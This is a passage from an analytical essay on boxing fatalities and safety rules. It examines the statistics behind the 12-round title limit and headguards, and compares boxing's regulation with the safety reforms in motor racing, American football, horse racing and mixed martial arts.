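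Title fights may still be more dangerous than other fights. Four of the 13 Nevada deaths on Svinth's list came in casino fights billed as world championships, which make up a small part of the state's boxing. The WBC had reason to worry about title fights, but most of the boxers who die never come close to fighting for a title.

### The list of deaths

Manuel Velazquez, who opposed boxing, started the collection in the 1940s. Svinth, who took it over in the 1990s, describes himself as neither for nor against the sport. Da Broi and colleagues analysed the April 2023 version. Of its 2,076 deaths, 294 (14.2%) occurred before 1880, when men fought with bare knuckles. Another 993 (47.8%) occurred between 1880 and the Second World War, and 789 (38.0%) after the war. Nearly three quarters of the deaths followed professional bouts.

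The total grows mainly because people keep searching old newspapers. It was 938 in July 2000, and of the 527 deaths that Svinth had added by November 2007, only about 60 had happened since then. Svinth also removes names from the list. *Death Under the Spotlight* (Svinth, 2011) removed George Stevenson, whose death supposedly led Jack Broughton to write the rules of 1743, in the oldest story of a boxing death that led to a rule. Svinth could find no newspaper report of the death, and a book from 1747 described Stevenson in the present tense, so the death may not have happened.

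### Shares and rates

Da Broi and colleagues had a recorded round for 1,008 deaths of professional boxers. The sixth round had the most, 125 (12.4%), followed by the tenth with 114 and the fifth with 101. Another 189 (18.8%) came after the twelfth round, which looks like strong evidence for the WBC's twelve-round limit.

But the 1,008 deaths cover three centuries and include bare-knuckle fights, which could last dozens of rounds because a round ended whenever a man went down. In Svinth's 2007 table, which starts in 1890, only 56 of 744 deaths (7.5%) came after the twelfth round. The bare-knuckle fights probably account for much of the difference.

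Both percentages are shares of deaths, so they don't show how dangerous a late round is. The risk is the number of deaths in late rounds divided by the number of late rounds fought. Few fights reach the late rounds. The best American figures are in the *Study on Health, Safety, and Equipment Standards for Boxing* (1998), which the federal act of 1996 ordered from NIOSH, the government's workplace safety institute. In New York in 1988, only 2% of 189 professional bouts were scheduled for 12 rounds or more, and just one knockout or stoppage came after the ninth round. Between 1976 and 1981 the state averaged 677 bouts and 2,907 rounds a year, a little over four rounds a bout.

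The risk of a late round depends on how many were fought, as an invented example shows. At New York's average, 1,000 bouts contain about 4,300 rounds. If ten of those bouts went the full 15 rounds, rounds 13 to 15 would make up 30 of the 4,300, or 0.7%. In Svinth's table those three rounds account for 33 of 744 deaths, or 4.4%, so a late round would be about six times as dangerous as the average one. If 100 of the bouts went 15 rounds, late rounds would make up about 7% of the total and, with the same share of deaths, would be safer than average. Nobody counted the rounds, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

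Sports Illustrated's count has the same limitation. It found very few deaths after the twelfth round, but that doesn't show that a fourteenth round was as safe as a fourth.

The peak at the sixth round is also misleading. Svinth's table has peaks at rounds four, six, eight, ten and twelve, which are the usual scheduled lengths of a professional fight. The tenth round has 92 deaths and the eleventh only 13. Every fight that goes to the judges ends in its last scheduled round, so a boxer who collapses in the dressing room after a six-round decision counts as a sixth-round death, whichever round the injury happened in. Da Broi and colleagues give the results of 254 fatal bouts since 1983, and 49 of them were decisions or draws. Svinth concluded that the last scheduled round is the most likely to end in tragedy, however long the fight. If he is right, a shorter limit may move some deaths to an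 earlier round without preventing them. We can't tell from his table whether the last round is more dangerous or whether more fights end in it.

The two tables also differ on amateurs. Svinth put 90 of 179 amateur deaths in the third round, while Da Broi and colleagues put 40 of 248 there and 112 in the first. Finding more deaths could not reduce the third-round count from 90 to 40, so either one table contains errors or the two sort the deaths differently.

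Svinth estimated some death rates by comparing deaths with the number of bouts. In the table below, an appearance means one boxer in one bout. Toughman contests are short tournaments for local people with little or no boxing experience.

| Kind of boxing | Deaths from bouts | Deaths per million appearances | Deaths per million minutes in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-knuckle, England, 1719–1824 | 24 | About 14,000 | Unknown |
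| Professional men, Nevada, 1979–2003 | 5 | 76 | 4.2 |
| Original Toughman, United States, 1979–2003 | 7 | 47 | 23.3 |
| Amateur men, United States, 1979–2003 | 7 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

Svinth gives Nevada's rate as 41.9 deaths per million minutes, but the decimal point is misplaced, because five deaths in 1.19 million minutes is 4.2 per million. With the corrected rate, Toughman contests, not professional bouts, are the most dangerous per minute.

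Modern professional boxing is far less deadly than bare-knuckle fighting was, even if the English figure is rough. A professional bout was about 12 times as dangerous for a boxer as an amateur bout, but only about three and a half times as dangerous per minute in the ring. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from professionals' longer bouts, which is the best numerical support for shorter fights in general. This evidence is weak because it rests on five deaths in one group and seven in the other, and on assumed average bout lengths. Amateurs also had stricter medical rules and, for most of the period, headguards.

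### The fall in deaths after 1983

Baird, Newman, Svinth and colleagues (2010), in *Mortality resulting from head injury in professional boxing*, analysed 339 professional deaths between 1950 and 2007. They found a significant fall after 1983, when title fights began to shorten, but found no link in their data between the fall and the number of rounds. They suggested that boxers were having shorter careers and fewer fights, and so taking fewer blows to the head over a lifetime, and that medical supervision and safety rules had improved. Their analysis did not test this hypothesis.

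The timing of the fall in deaths is also evidence against the 12-round limit as its main cause. Svinth's totals for all boxing, amateur and professional, fell from 148 deaths in the 1950s to 117 in the 1960s and 97 in the 1970s, before any sanctioning body had changed its rules. The total was 83 or 84 in each of the next two decades, then rose to 103 in the 2000s, perhaps because the internet made distant newspapers easier to search. His yearly figures add up to 92 deaths in the ten years to 1982 and 86 in the next ten. The existing long decline would make the years after 1983 look better than the years before, even without the WBC's change.

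There were probably fewer boxers too. NIOSH cites estimates of 5,000 licensed professionals in the United States in 1983 and 3,000 in the mid-1990s, a drop that could reduce deaths without making any fight safer. A review article, *Boxing-related head injuries* (2010), credits better ringside medicine and regulation with a "dramatic reduction in the fatality rate". That may be partly true, but calculating a fatality rate requires a reliable count of boxers, and NIOSH found that none existed.

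The evidence for shorter careers is better. *Neurological Disorders and Clinical Progression in Boxers from the 20th Century* (Castellani, Kostelecky and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 1931 and 2002 the average professional career fell from 19 years to five, and the average number of bouts from 336 to 13. The early figures probably describe busy, well-documented boxers better than the ordinary professional, but the decline itself is hard to doubt. The paper also reports fewer neurological problems in boxers from later in the century, which fits a fall in exposure to head blows.

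In Australia, boxers' careers began to get shorter in the early 1930s, as sports newspapers were writing more about "punch-drunk" boxers. *The Tragedy of the Punch Drunk*, a history of that coverage, describes the link as plausible but unproven. If the link is real, publicity about slow brain damage may have protected boxers by persuading them to retire earlier, without any new rule.

Da Broi and colleagues say that the WBC based its limit on a study with its medical advisers, which found that boxers suffered their worst injuries in rounds 13 to 15. They cite a 2007 ESPN article for this, not a medical paper. To judge the study, a reader would need to know how many boxers it covered, how the doctors measured injury, and whether they allowed for how few boxers reach those rounds. Without those details, the study is weak evidence against the published analysis.

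### Japan and Australia

Teramoto, Cross and colleagues (2018), in *Boxing Fatalities In Relation To Rule Changes In Japan*, studied 38 boxers who died after bouts under the Japan Boxing Commission between 1952 and 2016. In the 1990s the commission moved the weigh-in from the day of the fight to the day before, which gives boxers longer to recover from losing weight. It also banned six-ounce gloves. The researchers compared death rates in the five and ten years before and after each change and found no significant difference.

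Laboratory tests gave the glove ban a reasonable basis. NIOSH describes tests in which a six-ounce glove reached 2.7 times the speed of a 16-ounce one, and others in which heavier gloves softened the impact. Some doctors doubted how much this helped in a real fight, because gloves soak up sweat and get heavier.

The Japanese result is weaker evidence against the two rules than it sounds. Thirty-eight deaths in 64 years is about three every five years, so a rule that halved the risk could easily show no significant effect. The researchers concluded only that the changes "may not" reduce deaths. They also found that the boxers who died after the changes had fought more rounds in their last bout and were less likely to have lost the previous one by knockout. Perhaps officials had become better at keeping recently injured boxers out of the ring, so that long, hard fights caused a larger share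 of the deaths. That would give some support to the commission's decision in 2025 to shorten its regional title fights, but there were too few deaths to rely on this pattern.

Alevras, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *Boxing-related fatalities in Australia*, used newspaper reports to trace Australian boxing deaths back to 1832. The death rate was fairly steady from the 1870s through the 1930s, then fell steeply until the 1980s. State governments began to regulate boxing only in the mid-1970s, after most of the fall, and the researchers found no further improvement afterwards. They concluded that the regulations were either inadequate or poorly enforced.

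Another possibility is that little room for improvement remained. Eleven boxers have died since regulation began, about one every four years, so even a good law's effect would be hard to detect. According to Medical Xpress' *Boxing deaths show safety rules are not enough, says new study* (2022), three of the six most recent deaths came from injuries in training, where rules about bout length or ringside doctors do not help.

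Some of the earlier deaths may have had a local cause. Svinth found that most of the Australian deaths between 1915 and 1940 happened in the halls of one company, Stadiums Limited, where the house rule was "Box on". The gambling boss John Wren owned the company.

### Headguards

People in amateur boxing have argued about headguards for forty years. Olympic boxers had to wear them from 1984. *The Case for Protective Headguards in Amateur Boxing* (Le, Marchant and Le, 2025) says the sport adopted them in response to the American Medical Association's calls for a ban on boxing, when nobody had shown that they prevented concussion. In 2013 the International Boxing Association (IBA), then the world body for amateur boxing, banned headguards from senior men's contests, arguing that they gave boxers a false sense of security. It extended the ban to women in 2024.

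The association can cite a comparison of its bouts with and without headguards. Without them, stoppages for blows to the head fell from 57.8 to 33 per 1,000 hours of boxing, but cuts rose from 60.5 to 320.4 per 1,000 hours. In video of elite bouts, boxers without headguards moved more and defended themselves better, which might explain the fall in stoppages. But they also aimed more at the head, and the ratio of head punches to body punches rose from five to one to eight to one.

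But a stoppage is a referee's decision, and none of these studies properly measured concussion. The association also made other changes around the same time, including thicker gloves and a new scoring system, so the headguard may not explain the results. The association's own case rested on internal studies of more than 2,000 bouts that it never published. The WBC's evidence for 12 rounds had much the same weakness. Le and colleagues think entertainment may also have played a part, since spectators may prefer to see the boxers' faces.

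Laboratory tests bear more directly on fatal bleeding, because they measure how abruptly a blow spins the head, and that spinning tears the bridging veins. *Rotational head acceleration and traumatic brain injury in combat sports*, a systematic review, used 4,500 radians per second squared as a threshold for concussion. In two of the studies it reviewed, every punch without headgear exceeded that threshold. Headgear reduced the acceleration from a hook to 1,740, but a blow to the jaw still reached 7,173. Some frontal blows with headgear in other experiments spun the head more than blows without it in a separate study.

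Headguards therefore prevent cuts, and they might prevent some concussions, but nobody has shown how they affect the number of deaths. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless called for compulsory headgear in professional boxing after the two deaths in Tokyo. Boxing Canada brought headguards back for its own bouts in 2019, largely because of the cuts, and the American and Argentine federations did the same. In a Canadian poll, 71.5% of 431 respondents opposed any removal of headguards, though active boxers were less opposed than parents and ringside doctors.

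### Rules with and without evidence

The best-supported rules come from amateur boxing. In *Effectiveness of Protective Measures and Rules in Reducing the Incidence of Injuries*, Štyriak, Hadža and colleagues (2023) found only seven studies that tested protective measures in Olympic combat sports. One covered 59 years of amateur boxing tournaments. Knockouts became rarer after 1992, when computer scoring stopped rewarding the power of a punch, and also when two-minute rounds replaced three-minute ones. The standing eight count, which the WBC adopted after Kim's death, barely changed the knockout rate.

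Knockouts are a reasonable indicator of danger, because most recorded deaths follow one. The sport has abandoned several measures that seemed to help. From 2000 a referee had to stop a bout when one boxer fell 20 points behind, which ended more than 15% of contests. Officials dropped that rule in 2009 because it made bouts less attractive. Three-minute rounds returned the same year, probably for a similar reason, and officials ended computer scoring in 2013.

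Many of professional boxing's safety rules have no evidence for or against them. After a boxer died in 1979, New York introduced medical passports, suspensions after knockouts, an ambulance at every show and two ringside doctors with the power to stop a bout. (Da Broi and colleagues overgeneralize when they state that only the referee can stop a professional fight.) NIOSH found no report on whether any of these measures worked.

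Falls have also been neglected. Of the 340 deaths for which Svinth had a stated cause, he attributed 101 to falls and only 65 to blows. Padding under the canvas might therefore matter a good deal, but NIOSH could find no research on how much a ring needs.

Baird and colleagues recommended a compulsory brain scan after every knockout, and the American act of 2026, as introduced, included a similar requirement. A scan can keep an injured boxer out of his next fight, but it can't prevent the injuries he has just suffered. In Svinth's figures, earlier injuries caused 39 of the 340 deaths, or 11%.

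Stopping fights sooner could prevent more deaths, but it is harder to write into a rule. Reidar Lystad, one of the researchers on the Australian study, cites a video analysis of 60 professional boxing and mixed martial arts bouts in which 40% should have ended earlier. According to Live Science's *How a Boxing Match Turns Fatal*, the neurosurgeon Vincent Miele checked whether punch counts could serve as a warning sign. Fatal fights had far more punches than the average bout, but fewer than the classic fights in which both men survived. A punch limit low enough to stop the fatal fights would also have stopped many of boxing's most admired ones.

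Better records would answer some of these questions. Commissions would have to count the boxers, bouts and rounds in each jurisdiction and report every concussion, including those in training. Even then, deaths are too rare to test a rule on title fights. There were 174 world title fights in 1998, and at Nevada's overall rate, that many a year would produce one death about every 38 years. Even at ten times that rate, there would be one about every four years. The years from 1983 to 1988, when the WBC staged 12-round title fights and the IBF staged 15-round ones, were close to a natural experiment, but the period was far too short to show a difference in deaths.

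To compare fights of different lengths, researchers would need an outcome more common than death, such as signs of bleeding on brain scans taken after every title fight. They could now do this in Japan, where regional title fights last ten rounds and world title fights last 12.

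## Motor racing, football, horse racing and mixed martial arts

Boxing changed one prominent rule after a famous death, and nobody can show that the change saved lives. People have also died in public in other dangerous sports, some of which became much safer afterwards. Their histories help show which parts of boxing's record are typical of dangerous sports and which arise because boxers aim to hurt their opponents.

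### Motor racing

NASCAR, which runs the main American stock-car championships, is the clearest success. On 18 February 2001 Dale Earnhardt, a seven-time champion, hit the wall on the last lap of the Daytona 500 and died of a fracture at the base of the skull. In a crash the seat belts stop a driver's body while his head keeps moving, and the strain can break the bone. Three other drivers in NASCAR's national series, Adam Petty, Kenny Irwin and Tony Roper, had died of the same injury in the previous nine months.

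A remedy, the HANS device, was already on sale when Earnhardt died. The racing driver Jim Downing and his brother-in-law developed the device, a collar that tethers the helmet so that head and body move together, in 1986. They began selling it in 1991, according to Sports Illustrated's *Mandated 10 years ago, HANS device has ushered in era of safety* (2011). Earnhardt had decided against wearing one, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Making NASCAR safer since Earnhardt's death* (2011) reported that NASCAR's safety research director believed at least six drivers wore one on the day Earnhardt died.

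NASCAR made head restraints compulsory on 17 October 2001, eight months after the crash. By then 42 of the 43 drivers in its top series regularly wore one, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2001). Another driver, Blaise Alexander, had died of the same injury in a lesser series earlier that month. NASCAR's vice president, George Pyne, said the company had waited until teams were comfortable with the devices, because a driver who felt less safe could endanger everyone around him. The rule mostly confirmed a choice drivers had already made. It still mattered for some drivers, since nine had raced without a restraint that same week on a short track they thought less dangerous.

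The results are better than anything in boxing. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* reports that no driver died in its top three series in the 20 years after Earnhardt. Four deaths in nine months was an unusually bad run, so some improvement was likely anyway, but chance is a poor explanation for 20 years without a death. The collar was not the only reason. Between 2002 and 2005 the oval tracks replaced concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones made of steel and foam, and NASCAR later strengthened the belts and moved the driver towards the centre of the car. It also put data recorders in the cars from 2002, so engineers could learn from non-fatal crashes.

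Formula One also changed its rules after deaths. Roland Ratzenberger died in qualifying for the San Marino Grand Prix at Imola on 30 April 1994, and Ayrton Senna, a three-time world champion, died in the race the next day. The FIA, the sport's world governing body, cut the cars' aerodynamic grip within weeks, reduced engines from 3.5 to 3 litres for 1995 and set up an expert safety group under the sport's chief doctor. The next driver to die from a crash at a Grand Prix was Jules Bianchi, who went off the track in Japan in October 2014 and died the following July. Three trackside marshals were killed in those 20 years.

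No driver had died at a Grand Prix in the 12 years before Imola either, so its effect is easy to exaggerate. Ratzenberger, like the NASCAR drivers, died of a fracture at the base of the skull, but Formula One did not require the HANS device until 2003.

The worst disaster in motor racing led to cruder remedies. At Le Mans on 11 June 1955, Pierre Levegh's Mercedes struck a slower car and flew into the crowd, killing him and more than 80 spectators. The pit straight had changed little since the 1920s, although the cars had become far faster. France, Switzerland, West Germany and Spain suspended racing, and the organisers rebuilt the pits before the next year's event. Most countries lifted their bans once circuits had improved, but Switzerland kept circuit racing illegal for more than sixty years. The changes made after Le Mans protected spectators better than drivers, who still died often in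 the 1960s and 1970s.

### American football

According to American Heritage's *Inventing Modern Football*, President Theodore Roosevelt called representatives of Harvard, Yale and Princeton to the White House on 9 October 1905, near the start of the football season. He was mainly worried about foul play, and he thought a certain roughness was good for young men. The six guests promised to obey the rules, but the season got worse. The timing does not quite fit the usual story that Roosevelt forced the colleges to reform football because he was appalled by the deaths of 1905.

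The Chicago Daily Tribune's *Football Year's Death Harvest*, published on 26 November 1905, counted 19 dead and 137 injured, more than twice the average of the previous five years. American Heritage gives 23 deaths, only a handful of them in games between colleges. Harold Moore of Union College died after a kick to the head in a game against New York University. The university's chancellor, Henry MacCracken, responded by inviting other college presidents to a conference, which came within one vote of resolving to abolish the game as then played.

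A larger meeting of more than 60 colleges at the end of December appointed a new rules committee, which merged with the old one that a few eastern colleges had controlled. The 1906 rules legalised the forward pass and required a team to gain ten yards, instead of five, in three attempts. The aim was to spread the players out, because the most dangerous plays sent a mass of interlocked men at one point in the line.

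Deaths fell to 14, 15 and 10 over the next three seasons, then rose to around 30 in 1909. The dead that year included Eugene Byrne, the captain of the army's team, and Archer Christian of the University of Virginia. Football Archaeology's *Coming to America* says that the committee had adjusted its rules every year since 1906 but that they had still proved inadequate. In May 1910 the committee went further by banning players from linking arms and from pushing or pulling the ball carrier, requiring seven men on the line, and dividing the game into four quarters.

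The Harvard Crimson's *Injuries Fewer This Year* (1912) reported three deaths in 1912, all of high-school players, against 14 in each of the previous two years, and credited the new rules. The counts are rough. *Yankee Football*, a newspaper report from January 1911, put the 1910 deaths at 22, and neither total was adjusted for the number of players. Even so, the committee's willingness to correct its own rule probably did more to reduce deaths than the first reform, whereas boxing's sanctioning bodies never checked whether the 12-round limit had worked.

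Football's next large safety rule, the 1976 ban on blocking and tackling head first, did not follow a famous death. Researchers have counted the sport's deaths every year since 1931, and the *Annual Survey of Football Injury Research* (2013) attributes the ban to those counts. The survey's staff, at NCCSIR, an American centre that studies catastrophic sports injuries, have a reason to stress its influence, but a rule about head contact is what one would expect from such a record. In 1990, for the first time since the counting began, no player at any level died directly from an injury in play. *Traumatic Brain and Spinal Cord Fatalities* later found an average of 2.8 deaths a year among high-school and college players between 2005 and 2014.

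A safety rule that sounds sensible can still fail, so somebody has to check its effects. *Evaluating the Use of In-Game Rule Changes as a Primary Prevention Approach*, a review, includes eight studies of more recent football rules meant to reduce head collisions. Six found improvements, including one that reported a 40% fall in concussions in the professional league after a ban on lowering the helmet to hit an opponent. Concussions rose by 34% after a similar college rule, though better diagnosis could explain part of such a rise.

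Football neglected slow brain damage much as boxing did. A 1906 study of Harvard's players recorded 145 injuries in one season, 19 of them concussions. A historian quoted by the Harvard School of Public Health says the concern faded because football's supporters worked to change how the public saw the sport.

### Horse racing

Horse racing is the closest comparison to boxing, because until recently each American state regulated it through its own commission. Between late December 2018 and June 2019, 30 horses died at Santa Anita, a track near Los Angeles, and its owner stopped racing for most of March. These deaths were a small part of the national toll, but they drew attention because they happened in one place within a few months. Nationally, 441 thoroughbreds died of race-related injuries in 2019, according to Sport Resolutions' *US Supreme Court supports law*.

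Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in December 2020, two years after the first of the Santa Anita deaths. Members had been proposing a national anti-doping authority since at least 2015, and in March 2020 prosecutors had charged more than two dozen trainers, vets and others over the doping of racehorses. That scandal and the bill already before Congress probably contributed as much to the act's passage as the deaths did. The act replaced state rules for thoroughbreds with those of a private non-profit body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The track safety rules took effect in July 2022 and the drug rules in May 2023.

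HISA (2026) reported that in 2025 tracks under the new rules had 1.04 deaths for every 1,000 starts, against 1.21 at American tracks outside them, and presents the gap as evidence that national standards work. Thoroughbred Daily News' *2025 Equine Injury Metrics Show Lowest Rate of Fatal Injury Since 2009* gives a rate of 0.95 for tracks that voluntarily publish their figures, against 1.14 for those that don't. That gap is slightly larger, though publishing figures does not itself protect horses. Well-run tracks may be more willing both to publish and to accept federal rules, which is a reason to doubt HISA's conclusion.

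The trend is somewhat more favourable to the law. The Jockey Club, which keeps the industry's injury database, recorded 2.00 deaths per 1,000 starts in 2009, 1.39 in 2021 and 1.07 in 2025. About two thirds of the fall came before the rules began. But the rate fell by about 3% a year before 2021 and about 6% a year afterwards, so the national rules may have speeded up an existing improvement. The figures vary too much from year to year to be sure. Horse Racing Nation's *Racing-related fatality rate at HISA tracks hits historic low* reported a rate under HISA's rules of 1.23 in 2023 and 0.90 in 2024, before it rose again in 2025.

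HISA (2026) reported a rate of 1.01 for April to June 2026. During that period, a new charity paid to treat two injured horses that would otherwise have been put down, which would have raised the rate to 1.06. Saving them is a gain, but it makes the rate a weaker measure of how safe the racing is.

The law's opponents have fought it in court since it passed. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had given government power to a private body without enough public control. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change HISA's rules. The dispute then moved to enforcement, where the Sixth Circuit ruled in December 2025 that the FTC had enough control too. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's account, the court reasoned that HISA can investigate, search and fine people before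 the FTC has any say, and that the FTC cannot remove HISA's directors or take over enforcement.

The court suspended its ruling while HISA sought review, so the rules stayed in force in most places. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in May, according to the docket of *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026).

Separate court orders keep the national rules out of Louisiana and West Virginia. Texas tracks have avoided the rules for nearly two years by refusing to send their race broadcasts to bettors in other states, which has cost the tracks millions of dollars (Hegarty, 2026, *Court of Appeals strikes a blow to HISA*). HISA complains that tracks in these three states welcome people who have broken its rules elsewhere.

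The industry's largest companies don't reliably support HISA either. Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, won a ruling in April 2026 against the formula HISA used to charge fees. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* that the company has since asked the FTC to review how HISA is governed.

### Mixed martial arts and slap fighting

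Mixed martial arts, which combines punching and kicking with wrestling, got its safety rules without a death in a licensed American bout. The Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) began in 1993 and advertised fights with almost no rules. Senator John McCain, who was also working on the boxing safety act, urged every governor to ban them. About three dozen states did, and in 1997 the big cable companies stopped showing the events.

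The UFC needed venues and television to survive, so it added gloves, weight classes and timed rounds, and banned some of the most dangerous techniques. In April 2001 New Jersey's commission met promoters and other regulators to agree on the Unified Rules of Mixed Martial Arts. Larry Hazzard, who had opposed a 15-round Tyson fight, still ran the commission. Nevada accepted the sport a few months later. Lorenzo Fertitta, one of the UFC's new owners, had recently sat on Nevada's commission, which may have helped.

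The states could demand rules because the promoter wanted their permission to hold fights. Boxing promoters already had their venues and broadcasts when Duk Koo Kim died, so the commissions had nothing new to offer them. According to the Congressional Research Service, every state now permits mixed martial arts, which has become a business worth billions of dollars. It is harder to say whether the rules made the sport safer, because nobody has a reliable injury record for the early years. Sam Vasquez, who died in Houston in 2007, was the first fighter to die after a licensed American bout. Bills to extend the federal boxing safety law to mixed martial arts did not become law.

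Nevada had the same leverage over slap fighting, in which two people take turns hitting each other in the face with an open hand and may not defend themselves. Artur Walczak, a Polish competitor, was knocked out at an event in Wrocław in October 2021 and died about a month later. A year after the event, Nevada's commission agreed to license slap fighting at the request of Dana White, the UFC's president, who was starting a league. Stephen Cloobeck, who chaired the commission at the time, later said he had made a mistake.

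The commission's choice can be defended, because slap contests were already popular online and a licence brings doctors, medical tests and suspensions that an unlicensed event might lack. But the commission let slap fighting keep the undefended blow to the head, whereas mixed martial arts had to give up its most dangerous techniques to get a licence. Walczak had died abroad, at another company's event, and few Americans had heard of him.

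### What the safer sports had in common

| Case | Deaths | Response and who made it | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Mans, 1955 | Levegh and more than 80 spectators | Bans by governments; new pits by the organisers | Days for the bans, a year for the pits | Drivers kept dying in racing |
| Football, 1905 | 19 to 23 players | Open play, by the colleges' joint committee | A few months | 14, 15 and 10 deaths, then about 30 in 1909 |
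| Football, 1909 | About 30 players | No linked arms or pushing, by the same committee | About 6 months | 14 to 22 deaths in 1910, 3 in 1912 |
| Imola, 1994 | 2 drivers | Slower cars and a safety group, by the FIA | Weeks | No fatal Grand Prix crash for a driver until 2014 |
| NASCAR, 2000–2001 | 4 drivers | Head restraints, by NASCAR | 17 months from the first death, 8 from the last | No deaths in the top three series in 20 years |
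| Santa Anita, 2018–2019 | 30 horses | National rules, by Congress and HISA | 2 years to the act, 3½ to the first rules | Deaths per start already falling, perhaps faster since |
| Slap fighting, 2021 | 1 competitor in Poland | None; Nevada issued a licence | None | Unknown |

One explanation for the difference is that the successful sports each had a central authority. NASCAR could announce a rule on a Wednesday and enforce it that weekend. Boxing's authority is split between commissions and rival sanctioning bodies, so one sanctioning body could stage 15-round title fights for years after another had declared them unsafe. A standing body can also revise a rule that fails, as football's committee did in 1910.

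Central control does not explain when a sport acts, though. NASCAR had the same power in 2000, when three drivers died, and Hagerty's *Remembering Dale Earnhardt, 20 years later* says that talk of reform that year led to little concrete action. Horse racing, by contrast, became considerably safer while dozens of state commissions still ran it. It did have a national injury count from 2009, just as football had a yearly count and NASCAR had data recorders. A shared record may matter as much as a shared regulator, and it is easier to set up.

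I think the kind of remedy matters more than how a sport's regulation is organised. Protective collars and softer walls don't change how a motor race looks, because drivers don't win by crashing. Football's reform did change the game, but the forward pass turned out to be exciting, and by the 1920s colleges were building huge stadiums. Boxing has no comparable remedy that would make it safer and keep its appeal.

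Racetracks may give up a safety measure if it causes other problems. In HISA's figures for the spring of 2026, horses died at a rate of 0.40 per 1,000 starts on synthetic surfaces, 0.93 on dirt and 1.41 on turf, though HISA warns that one or two deaths could change some of these rates a lot. Santa Anita switched to a synthetic surface in 2007 but went back to dirt in 2010 after drainage problems.

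Money is the remaining explanation. Earnhardt was NASCAR's biggest star, and he died in the first race of a six-year television deal worth $2.8 billion, according to Gelston's *Death of Dale Earnhardt in 2001 Daytona 500*. UPI's *Tributes, questions on Dale Earnhardt fatal crash anniversary* (2016) says that officials quickly realised they could not afford to lose more star drivers. The former driver Kyle Petty, whose son Adam was one of the three who died in 2000, told Fox Sports much the same in *How Dale Earnhardt's death sparked NASCAR's safety revolution*.

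This motive protects people according to what they are worth to the business. Santa Anita lost a month of racing and might have lost its licence, so its owner had a reason to act. A boxing promoter has less reason to act when his fighter kills an unknown challenger, because he can still promote that fighter.

### Deaths that changed nothing

All the cases above except slap fighting are well known because something changed afterwards, so they make deaths seem far more likely to lead to rules than they are. A fair test would start with a list of deaths chosen without regard to the outcome and count how many led to a rule. Boxing comes closest to having such a list, and most of the deaths on it led to no rule.

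NASCAR offers a small version of the test, because the same company faced four deaths from the same injury, with the same remedy on sale throughout. It made a rule only after the fourth. Even here the cause is unclear. Earnhardt, the fourth driver to die, was by far the most famous, but a fourth death might have been enough whoever had died.

Football deaths had also drawn publicity before 1905. In 1897 Richard Von Gammon of the University of Georgia died from an injury in a game against Virginia. The state legislature voted to abolish football, but the governor refused to sign the bill and an attempt to override him failed. An editorial that November, *Football*, called the game unquestionably brutal but compared Gammon's death to accidents in boating and cycling. It argued that legislators should study the game and remove what was dangerous. The colleges did roughly that in 1906, after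 many more deaths.

At the 2008 Kentucky Derby, the filly Eight Belles finished second, broke both front ankles and was put down on the track on national television. A House subcommittee held a hearing within weeks, but Congress passed no law on racehorse safety for another 12 years. Her case was similar to Santa Anita's in most ways, but it involved a single death, and there was no doping prosecution and no bill with enough support to pass.

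Looking only at successes can also give a false idea of why they succeeded. The Isle of Man TT, a motorcycle race on public roads, has a single organiser and a worldwide audience, and more than 250 riders have died on its course since 1911. Its organisers have added medical cover and safety measures, but stone walls and houses still line the road. People come to see riders pass them at nearly 200 miles an hour. Six competitors died from crashes at the 2022 event, and the races went ahead the following year.

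## Promoters, commissions and weak enforcement in boxing

NASCAR could make its drivers wear head restraints because a driver who refused had no comparable series to join. An American boxing commission has much less power over the people it regulates, because a promoter who dislikes its rules can take the fight to a state that protects boxers less.

### Why a commission says yes

GAO's *Professional Boxing* (2003), a review by the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, lists 777 professional events in the United States in 2001. California hosted the most, 85, or 11% of the total. Even the busiest commission therefore oversaw a small part of the sport, and a promoter unhappy with it could take events to about 50 other places.

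Suppose a commission's doctor thinks a famous heavyweight has taken too many punches. The commission can refuse him a licence, but then the state loses the ticket tax and hotel bookings, and the official who refused has to explain this to the governor. The boxer is also no safer if another state will license him. Officials therefore have a reason to grant the licence even if they have never taken a favour from a promoter. The federal ban on commission members accepting pay from the industry does not remove this incentive.

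Tribal commissions have an even plainer conflict of interest, because a tribe may own the casino that stages the fight. An entertainment manager told Congress in 2002 that state commissions were mostly underfunded and dominated by political appointees who knew little about boxing. He wasn't a neutral witness, because managers have their own quarrels with commissions, but several commissions also told GAO that they were underfunded.

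### Fights and boxers that moved

Jerry Quarry, a former heavyweight contender, boxed six rounds in October 1992 in Colorado, which had no boxing commission at the time. He was 47, and tests for Sports Illustrated almost ten years earlier had shown signs of brain damage. He earned about $1,000 for the fight and died in 1999 with severe dementia.

In April 1999 Stephan Johnson lost by knockout in Toronto, and Ontario's commission suspended him on medical grounds. He then boxed in South Carolina and Georgia, and in Atlantic City that November, where Paul Vaden knocked him out. Johnson died two weeks later. Nobody can be certain that the Toronto knockout contributed to his death, but a shared list of suspensions should prevent a boxer who is medically suspended in one place from risking his life in another.

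Some commissions refuse to license a boxer because of his conduct. Nevada denied Mike Tyson a licence in January 2002, days after he brawled with Lennox Lewis at a press conference, and gave up one of the richest fights in history. Memphis staged it in June. California revoked Antonio Margarito's licence in 2009 after inspectors found a hardened substance in his hand wraps, which could have badly hurt an opponent. It refused him a new licence in August 2010. Texas licensed him within days, and he fought Manny Pacquiao in a football stadium near Dallas that November.

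Margarito left that fight with a broken eye socket, and New York hesitated to license him for his next big fight, in December 2011. His promoter, Bob Arum, talked of moving the fight to another state. New York then sent Margarito to an eye specialist and granted the licence less than two weeks before the fight. The specialist may well have been right to clear him, but a commission shouldn't have to make a medical decision while the promoter is looking at other venues.

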